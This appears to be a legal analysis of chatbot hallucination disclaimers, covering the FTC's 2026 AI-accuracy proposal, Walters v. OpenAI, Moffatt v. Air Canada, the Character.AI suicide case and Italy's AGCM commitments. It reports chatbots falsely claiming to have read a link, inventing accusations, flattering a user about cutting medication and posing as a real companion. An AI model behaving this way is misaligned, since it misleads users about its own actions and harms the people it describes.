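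*Macquarie* is not a general permission to stay silent, because other parts of securities law punish companies for omitting facts they had to report, and the government can enforce reporting duties itself. The case suggests that a disclosure rule should state what companies must report and who can enforce it, because courts are reluctant to infer a duty to disclose from a ban on misleading people.

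### Why "results not typical" stopped being enough

A short caution may not correct a misleading claim, and the FTC has evidence of this from diet advertising. Its 1980 guidelines let advertisers use a testimonial from an unusually successful customer if they clearly disclosed either what customers generally achieve or that the endorser's experience had limited application. Advertisers mostly chose the second, vaguer option, for example by showing a woman who had lost fifty pounds above the words "results not typical".

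Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis tested advertisements with testimonials in studies for the FTC. Some versions carried a clear and prominent "Results not typical". Others had a blunter disclaimer that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were not likely to have similar results. Neither disclaimer adequately reduced the impression that the testimonials were representative. In 2009 the FTC withdrew the safe harbour for such disclaimers. If a testimonial suggests a typical result that the advertiser cannot support, the advertiser now has to disclose what customers can generally expect. The FTC did not rule out that a strong disclaimer could work in a particular advertisement, and suggested that advertisers test theirs.

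Like "results not typical", "AI can make mistakes" warns people that good results are not guaranteed without indicating what to expect. Dieters get their favourable impression from somebody else's success, whereas chatbot users have usually had many right answers themselves, which may make a short caution even easier to disregard. The studies also measured what readers concluded from an advertisement, not what they then did. They are good evidence that a prominent disclaimer can fail, but they don't show that disclosing a typical error rate would change how people use a chatbot.

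### DoNotPay and Workado

The FTC's recent cases against AI companies have mostly been about claims the companies made for their products. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. A January 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the limitations of its legal features. The FTC used this disclosure as a remedy, after customers had relied on the product.

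Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only about 53% accurate on nonacademic text because the underlying model had been trained on academic writing. The FTC issued its final order in August 2025. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) treats such cases as applications of ordinary deception law. The companies made specific, falsifiable claims without the evidence to support them.

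Neither case penalised a company for staying silent. If Workado had published no figure, the FTC would have needed to argue that a detector with accuracy close to chance was unfit for sale, or that saying nothing about its accuracy was unfair. The FTC might well have won, but the case would have been harder to make. The law therefore gives cautious providers some reason not to publish accuracy figures. As Workado's 98% claim shows, a figure from tests on one kind of text can badly mislead people who use the product on another, so a rule requiring accuracy figures would also have to require a description of the test.

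### The FTC's 2026 theory of steering

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and to state laws that require changes to their "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) responded on July 1 by voting 2–0 to propose a policy statement. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in the Federal Register six days later, mainly claims that a company probably deceives users if, without telling them, it steers its model's answers towards goals they did not ask for and would not expect.

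The argument starts from advertising slogans that the FTC collected. Sayyed quotes some of them, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC reads these and other statements as an implied promise that the systems aim for the best possible output within technical and resource limits. It adds that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. If the company has secretly given the model another goal, users may pay for a product that does not work as advertised and rely on answers that are worse by design.

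The law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), lists the FTC's examples of hidden steering: adjusting factual answers to suit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The company's motive is irrelevant. The FTC accepts that models must balance aims such as brevity and accuracy, and that someone writing fiction may want invented facts. It also exempts blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks.

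Under the FTC's proposal, a company can still steer its model if it discloses this prominently and persistently. A clause in the terms of service or a single notice in fine print is not enough. The further the practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) describes the requirement as repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure. This standard is consistent with the Listerine and testimonial cases, and most providers' notices would not meet it. It is arguably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone interested in the limitations of chatbots, although the FTC wrote it with ideology in mind.

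The FTC also targets state AI laws, singling out Colorado's revised AI Act. In its view, the Act exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, and so pushes them to alter what their models produce. The FTC says that obeying such a law is no defence to deception. It also argues that federal law overrides these state laws because they conflict with Section 5, a form of implied preemption. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the proposal goes far beyond the usual deception cases by covering how companies design a model as well as what they claim about a product.

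### Objections to the proposal

The theory depends on what consumers expect, but the evidence it offers for that is weak. The 1983 statement allows the FTC to infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone when the meaning is clear, but otherwise calls for outside evidence, such as a survey. Sayyed doubts that people infer one precise promise about training objectives from different companies' slogans. Many of the slogans look like puffery, vague boasting that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The 90% figure shows that people rely on answers, but they may still expect the product to balance accuracy against safety, law and tone.

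The FTC once dismissed a complaint for lack of such evidence. Its staff had alleged that unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska misled buyers into thinking that Alaska Natives had made them by hand, but had not shown that buyers believed this. The chatbot case is even harder to make because most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll said they trust AI-generated information only some of the time or less. People who check few answers and distrust many of them may have no settled expectation that a provider could fail to meet.

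Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, compares the proposal to the FTC's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, and objects that the proposal does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major providers' statements about their products and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement. Both objections concern the evidence in the record, and the FTC could address them by commissioning the kind of research it used for testimonials.

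The FTC's proposal also faces the criticism that it is selective, which more evidence would not resolve. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples all concern left-leaning goals, while footnotes exempt safety refusals without analyzing what users expect. A user is also steered away from her goal when a model quietly declines her request or waters down its answer for safety reasons. A neutral rule would cover any undisclosed objective that consumers demonstrably do not expect and would care about.

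Critics also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that a chatbot's answers are generally its developer's speech and seldom commercial advertising, so the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without policing content. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not assess it without evaluating the news. They also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that government may not try to "un-bias" private expression.

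The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) makes a similar argument in comments filed jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. The groups say that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers makes the problem worse. They also fear jawboning, in which officials use vague threats to pressure companies without going to court. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to its core work of protecting consumers. Free-market organisations also filed comments, including the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

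The FTC answers that it would be holding companies to their own promises, and that deception has never had much constitutional protection. This argument works for a claim such as "98% accurate", but less well for "truth-seeking AI companion", because judging whether a company has broken that promise requires deciding what is true on disputed questions. *Moody* did not settle how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs, as Sayyed acknowledges, so the critics cannot be sure of winning either.

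The argument about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. The FTC itself says that disclosure prevents deception by changing what users expect, so a company in Colorado could adjust its model as the state requires and tell users that it has done so. Sayyed and the International Center for Law & Economics both conclude that there is no true conflict between state and federal law, and without one there is little case for preemption. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that complying with consumer protection laws is not deceptive, and that much of the conduct those laws regulate is more likely to be deceptive.

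The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The statement would show which cases the FTC intended to bring, but the agency would still have to persuade a court in each case.

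### Would the theory reach error rates?

On its face, the proposal does not require providers to disclose how often their chatbots are wrong, and its theory of deception would not cover a provider that says nothing about its error rate. Spencer Fane reports that hallucinations caused by genuine technical limits would not violate Section 5 on their own, though a company that overstated how rarely its system errs could still be deceiving people. A provider that called its chatbot "almost never wrong" would be in much the same position as Workado.

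The line between design and technical limits is less firm than this suggests, and sycophancy is the clearest example. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so training can reward approval at the expense of accuracy. A provider that knew this and carried on would be offering a product trained toward a goal its users had not asked for. When ChatGPT told Bowen Wan that she could "absolutely" cut her pills, the answer was of little use to her as advice, even if it improved her opinion of the product. If "equity" goals count as steering, training for approval arguably should too. Providers could reply that they never intended their models to flatter anyone, and Steptoe does describe the theory as one about intentional steering. But that reply is less convincing once a company has measured the problem and released the model anyway.

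Even hallucination depends partly on developers' choices. Szóka and colleagues note that the FTC quotes OpenAI's September 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, as evidence of what the company promises. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that models guess partly because common tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for answering "I don't know". A developer could train a model to decline more questions, but the product would be less helpful. The FTC's proposal provides no way to decide whether a high rate of guessing is a technical limit or an undisclosed objective.

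The older law is a better basis than the steering theory for requiring providers to disclose error rates. If a provider advertises its chatbot for health questions but doesn't disclose its finding that the chatbot often misses drug interactions, the omission could be a half-truth or could falsely imply that the product is fit for that use. Health information is material under the 1983 statement, and the FTC would not need to prove a hidden agenda. The provider would point to its notice about mistakes, and the FTC would cite the Listerine case in response. If the chatbot is not sold for a particular use, the same silence is closer to a pure omission, and the FTC would have to show that disclosure was worth its cost.

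A requirement to publish error rates would also be easier to defend constitutionally than a requirement to disclose ideology, because error rates on a defined test can be checked in a way that fairness cannot. Courts allow the government to compel factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, and Sayyed thinks a safe harbour limited to accurate facts about a system's objectives and limitations would avoid the constitutional problem. Szóka and colleagues are more hostile to compelled disclaimers, but they accept that the FTC might have a viable case against an AI service that made objectively disprovable health claims.

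The nearest precedent for requiring such a figure is a 1979 rule on home insulation. Buyers could not compare products because sellers had no standard way of measuring them, so the FTC prescribed a test and required sellers to disclose the result, the R-value, in advertising. It based the general requirement on unfairness and did not have to show that every seller who omitted the figure was misleading people. Chatbot users have much the same problem, since they have no common measure for comparing products' errors. But insulation has one main purpose, and its R-value is useful to nearly every buyer. A chatbot would need separate figures for legal citations, drug interactions and email addresses, and the FTC would have to update the tests as the models changed.

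## Court cases on whether a warning protects the provider

The FTC can act against a misleading omission before anyone has lost money, but people whom a chatbot has already harmed have to sue. The provider will usually respond that it warned its users. This defense helps most when the case depends on what a reasonable person would have believed, and least when the claimant argues that the provider could have made the product safer.

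### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and supplied only a link.

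OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one side's account, but it quotes the chat log. ChatGPT first replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, and ChatGPT answered yes and identified the accused man as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. Walters had never managed the foundation's money, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

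Riehl had seen several generic warnings by then. OpenAI showed one at sign-up or login, and in its terms of use, which he had accepted twice, it advised users to check the accuracy of answers. A line under the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also given him a targeted warning when it replied that it could not open his link. It gave a second targeted warning, that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, only after the false accusation, when he asked for news reports about the case.

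Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Under Georgia law, he had to show that a reader could reasonably understand ChatGPT's statement as describing actual facts about him. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the complaint and that the lawsuit was newer than its training data. Riehl had also received repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He had the real complaint for comparison, established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

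The warning about the link was much stronger than the general ones because it explained why this particular summary could not be genuine. But ChatGPT then contradicted it, and a reader told a minute later that it could open the link might reasonably conclude that the second attempt had worked. The notice about September 2021 came too late to affect Riehl's first reading, although *Defamation in the AI Era*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the test allows a reader "time for reflection".

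According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, Riehl testified that he briefly suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. He searched for the accusation, looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case, and phoned the head of the foundation. The warnings may have encouraged him to check, but most readers would not have had the complaint or known whom to call.

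### How much the warnings contributed

Walters would have lost without the warnings. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, another law firm's summary, sets out three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient by itself:

- The answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact and Riehl did not believe it.
- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and as a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
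- He could not recover damages. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The warnings also helped OpenAI on the second ground, as evidence of care. But Judge Cason also relied on an expert's testimony, which Walters did not rebut, that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes.

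Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this kind of lawsuit has no future, since every large provider can add one. He is also wary of judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company that dominates an industry largely sets that practice. The D.C. Circuit had much the same worry about letting doctors' customs determine what patients are told.

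AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. The argument about reducing errors is sound as far as it goes, but the argument about warnings is weaker. The court did not examine whether the general notices changed anyone's behaviour, so a provider gains as much from a notice users ignore as from one they heed. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, adds that as people come to trust chatbots more and use them at work, courts may find it harder to assume that users doubt the answers.

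### Moffatt v. Air Canada and reasonable reliance

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

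The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. It did not consider a disclaimer in the chat, so the last column below is an estimate of how much one might have helped the airline.

| What the customer must prove | The tribunal's finding | What a warning might change |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, because it was selling a service to a consumer | Very little |
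| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Yes; an employee had admitted to "misleading words" | Something, if it clearly qualified the statement |
| It made the statement negligently | Yes; Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Something, as evidence of care |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Yes; Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another | The most |
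| That reliance caused a loss | Yes; Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare | Something, if the customer would have heeded it |

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy on the linked page. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling this "a remarkable submission." The airline also cited its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal never considered whether they could have excluded liability.

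The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. A note beside the answer asking customers to confirm refund rules on the bereavement page would have given him one. A general warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" would probably have helped the airline less, because customers can fairly expect an airline to know its own refund policy, and only the airline can make its chatbot match that policy.

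The fireworks company would have more trouble using *Moffatt* against OpenAI, because OpenAI does not run the Industrial Relations Commission and never took responsibility for knowing its email address. If the Commission's own chatbot had invented the address, the facts would be very close to those in *Moffatt*.

OpenAI brought an expert to describe its work on hallucinations as evidence that it had taken care, while Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A provider that wants to defend itself against a negligence claim should therefore keep records of its testing as well as display a warning.

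### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Product liability law depends less on what users believed. In the United States, a product can be defective because the maker built one item badly, the whole design is unsafe, or the instructions or warnings are inadequate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, requires sellers to give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks, but not about risks that are obvious or generally known. A design is defective under the Restatement if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Some states use other design tests, such as whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

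Sellers have to meet both duties. If a company can reasonably remove a danger, the *Restatement* requires it to do so even if it warns users, because some will miss or forget the warning. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic ignored a clear label warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded when he tried it. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury could find that a safer design for the tyre's inner edge would have prevented the accident.

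A chatbot provider could face the same argument over the woman who takes lithium and asks about ibuprofen. A notice that answers may overlook drug interactions would not excuse the provider if it could cheaply have made its product ask about other medicines before giving a dose. The same is true of notices that regulators demand, such as those Italy's competition authority has sought about hallucinations, which may satisfy the regulator without showing that the design was reasonable.

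Whether a warning protects the provider depends largely on whether a safer design is practical. OpenAI's expert in the Walters case said that nobody could predict and prevent every hallucination, and that checking each answer as the model produced it would destroy much of the product's value. That is a good reason not to require perfect accuracy, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes. ChatGPT had at first correctly refused to summarise a link it could not open. If OpenAI had designed it to keep refusing when Riehl sent the link again, it would not have accused Walters of anything. Walters sued only for defamation, so the court did not have to consider this alternative.

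### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A chatbot may not be a product, since companies usually describe software as a service and a chatbot's answers are words. A federal court in Florida considered this question in the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The chatbot imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google in October 2024.

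According to Tech Policy Press, Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The New York Times had reported that a line above the chats reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Such a line is a reasonable precaution against false facts, but it does much less to protect a boy who has become attached to a character. Garcia alleged that the app presented itself as a real person and even a lover.

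In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the wrongful death claim survived, but the judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the strict liability claim for defective design also survived.

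Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's main distinction. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Product liability is therefore probably more useful against design flaws, such as weak safeguards for children and arguably training that rewards flattery, than against a single invented fact, which looks more like an idea or expression. The victim of an ordinary hallucination might have to rely on negligence or defamation instead.

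The judge ruled before hearing any evidence, when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or decide what warning would have been adequate. Goldman cautions in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope about how such cases will end.

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case did not go to trial. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Some states have since required reminders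 and warning labels on companion chatbots, but the case leaves open whether such a notice would have protected the company.

### People who never see the warning

Riehl could read the notice under the text box and decide how much to trust the answer, but Walters, whom the answer described, had no such choice. A warning protects the person a chatbot describes only if the reader takes the warning seriously.

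Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with search results, falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company in the state, for deceptive practices. The company alleges that many readers believed the statement. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company claims $110 million to $210 million in damages. Wolf River could not have protected itself through any warning Google gave its users.

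Suppose 1,000 people read a false accusation against a builder. A warning leads 900 of them to disregard it, but the other 100 believe it and hire someone else. Under the reasoning in Walters' case, the builder has no claim over any of the 1,000 if a reasonable reader would have disregarded the accusation, even though the warning prevented only 90% of the harm.

English law can avoid some of this problem. Tedone explains that claimants in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement. Walters would probably have lost there too, but an English court could have decided the case on whether Riehl believed the statement, without giving a general disclaimer much weight.

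### Rulings from 2026

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools invented between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal conviction. Google argued that its accuracy warnings would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers, and cited Walters' case. Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the lawsuit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026.

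The Delaware judge did not decide whether a disclaimer can defeat such a claim. The Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas the Delaware court did not yet know what Google's notice said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen it. A provider that intends to rely on its notice will therefore need to prove which version each reader saw. Delaware law also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement.

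Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that the right people at Google knew about these particular falsehoods and did nothing, a general warning to users would be a weak defense. At this stage he only had to show that his claim was conceivable. The judge even accepted, for now, an AI tool's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, which Google understandably called unreliable.

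A German court was less receptive to the idea that users should check for themselves. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had linked the publishers to scams and to unrelated companies. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that anyone who publishes a false statement is generally still liable even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper can be liable to the subject of a false headline. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

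ASIS International reported that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient. But the court noted in its judgment that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so a provider that displays a clear notice could still try to distinguish the case. That provider would find the point about usefulness harder to answer, because a company that sells its product as a way to avoid reading the sources cannot easily argue that everyone should have read them.

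The Munich court issued an injunction, which German law allows without fault, so the ruling does not establish that Google would owe damages. ASIS International says Google plans to appeal. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements.

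### Making liability depend less on disclosure

Legislators could settle the question by making liability depend less on warnings. A New Jersey bill would introduce strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. A model bill written by the privacy group EPIC would also give less weight to what the provider disclosed.

The main argument for this approach is about incentives. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about drug doses in a year, and ten of the answers cause injuries that cost $50,000 each, or $500,000 in all. A design change costing $200,000 would prevent six of the injuries, and a warning under the chat box would prevent one. If the warning is a complete legal defence, the provider saves $500,000 by displaying it and has no financial reason to change the design. Under strict liability, the warning saves the provider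 only $50,000 and the design change saves up to $300,000, so the provider has good reason to do both.

Judge Cason rejected Walters' negligence argument because it amounted to strict liability. In her view, it would make a developer that operates a large language model liable for any mistaken output, however much care it took to reduce errors. In practice the liability would be narrower, since claimants would still have to prove that an answer harmed them, and most wrong answers do no serious harm. The Munich court observed that Google had not substantiated its claim that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

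Providers might stop answering useful questions, which is more worrying. The provider in the example could avoid the whole $500,000 by having its chatbot refuse to discuss doses, and it would lose little revenue if most of its users pay nothing. Users would lose 999,990 answers that injured nobody, some of which may have prevented an overdose. Small developers would find the risk harder to bear than OpenAI or Google would, because one serious claim could bankrupt a small developer.

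Strict liability would also weaken the reward for openness that AEI sees in the Georgia ruling. A provider would still benefit from a warning that prevented injuries, but not from one that users ignored. It seems harsh to hold a company liable for the injury of a user who read "do not combine this with lithium" and did so anyway, but much less harsh if the only warning was that AI can make mistakes.

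## Italy's cases on hallucination warnings: DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI

A regulator can change what a provider tells its users even if no user sues. In 2025 Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened cases against three chatbot companies because it thought they had not warned Italians clearly enough about hallucinations. The companies were DeepSeek, a Chinese developer; Mistral AI, the French developer of Le Chat; and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose app NOVA AI gives access to other companies' models. All three agreed to show new warnings, and AGCM closed the cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine.

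### The EU rule on misleading omissions

AGCM relied on articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which implement the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 7 of the directive, a company misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that consumer's decision. Hiding the information, giving it late or presenting it unclearly also counts. Authorities must take into account limits on space and any steps the company took to inform consumers elsewhere, so a short line with a link can be enough.

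Unlike American law on deception, Article 7 requires no misleading claim, so it can cover a pure omission. That mattered for DeepSeek, which offered its chatbot free and did no advertising in Italy beyond posting news on its own channels, so it had made few claims that an omission could make misleading.

If a company invites consumers to buy at a stated price, Article 7 treats a list of facts as material, including the product's main characteristics. In other cases, the authority must decide what information the average consumer needs in the circumstances. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Under the directive, the test is expressly not statistical, so AGCM could judge for itself how a typical Italian would react, without the kind of survey that critics want from the FTC.

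In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case that also involved AGCM, an Italian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should extend beyond *homo economicus*, the rational chooser of economic theory (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025). The Court's answer allows authorities to take account of cognitive biases, according to Poznański in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*. This could be important for chatbots, because people may know that chatbots make mistakes and still accept a fluent answer.

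Opening a free chatbot is less obviously a "transactional" decision, which is the kind the directive covers. Such decisions include whether and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product. The European Commission reads the term broadly to include any decision concerning a purchase, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance*, but DeepSeek's users were not purchasing anything.

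AGCM gave its answer in the notice that opened the DeepSeek case, printed in its *Bollettino n. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025). It argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is a commercial decision, and cited Italian rulings that protect consumers who pay nothing. In one of these, a 2019 ruling, a court in Lazio considered it irrelevant that a service was free, because the company still used its website to attract consumers. This seems right for a business that competes for users before it charges them.

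AGCM also argued that a missing warning affects what people later do with answers about health, money or the law. This argument is closer to the real harm but fits the directive less well, because taking three ibuprofen tablets on a chatbot's advice is only loosely a decision about the chatbot.

### What AGCM objected to

The line under DeepSeek's chat box read "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM said this was too generic to warn the average consumer, clearly and immediately, that answers might be inaccurate, misleading or invented. "For reference only" does sound more like a legal formula than a statement that the answer may be false. The line also appeared only in English, even when the question and answer were in Italian.

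DeepSeek was more candid in its terms of use, where it warned of errors and omissions and told users not to base any action on the answers. But users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link to find the terms, which were also in English. The home, sign-up and log-in pages contained no warning. AGCM concluded that people would choose DeepSeek because they mistakenly believed they could rely on it fully.

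Mistral had no warning in its chat window. Its help centre did have one, but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach it, and it seemed to exist only in English and French, according to AGCM's opening notice as quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025). (AGCOM is Italy's communications regulator.)

NOVA AI gave no hallucination warning, even in its terms. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that AGCM inferred NOVA AI could hallucinate from the warnings that the companies behind the underlying models gave their own users. People who used the same models through NOVA AI never saw those warnings. AGCM also objected that ScaleUp was selling subscriptions without making clear which models subscribers would get or what the app added to those models.

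DeepSeek replied that no provider has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that its users were already well enough informed. Besides the warning under the chat box, it had been adding a similar warning in English to answers on sensitive subjects.

Mistral made a better argument, telling AGCM that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that users had to accept its terms in a pop-up before they started, and that Le Chat itself generally advised people to check important answers (summarised in AGCM (2026)). If the average consumer is reasonably well-informed, AGCM should take common knowledge into account, as the court did in *Canterbury*, and the American polls show widespread distrust of chatbots. AGCM's opening notices cited no evidence that Italians are more trusting, and it never had to address the argument because the companies offered commitments.

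### The commitments

Under Article 27(7) of the Consumer Code, AGCM can make a company's promises binding and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. It accepted DeepSeek's promises in AGCM (2025) and Mistral's two months later. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, details the NOVA AI case.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 2 April 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
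| Commitments accepted | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| Permanent line in the chat, translated | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more"; in the app, "Possible errors in answers. Learn more" | "AI answers may not be accurate. Verify that the information is correct" |
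| Who sees the line in Italian | People who write in Italian | People whose browser or app is set to Italian | In the app, people with an Italian internet address |
| On the sign-up page | The same warning, above the button | A link to the terms | The same warning |
| Time allowed | 90 days | Four months to translate the website; the rest was already done | 60 days |
| Report to AGCM | Within 120 days | Within 120 days | Within 90 days |

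In all three products the line links to terms of service in Italian. The companies use different methods to decide who sees the line itself in Italian. Mistral AI explains in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* that it did not want to go by the language of each question, partly to limit the data it processes and partly because the interface would keep changing for people who write in several languages. An Italian whose browser is set to English will still get the English line from Mistral, but not from DeepSeek.

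Mistral also promised to use larger type and stronger contrast, and to link to its terms from the chat menu, the log-in page and the app stores. It expanded the terms to tell users that answers "may occasionally be inaccurate" and should not replace professional advice. Mistral gives no error rate more specific than "occasionally", and AGCM's decision contains no figure to support that word.

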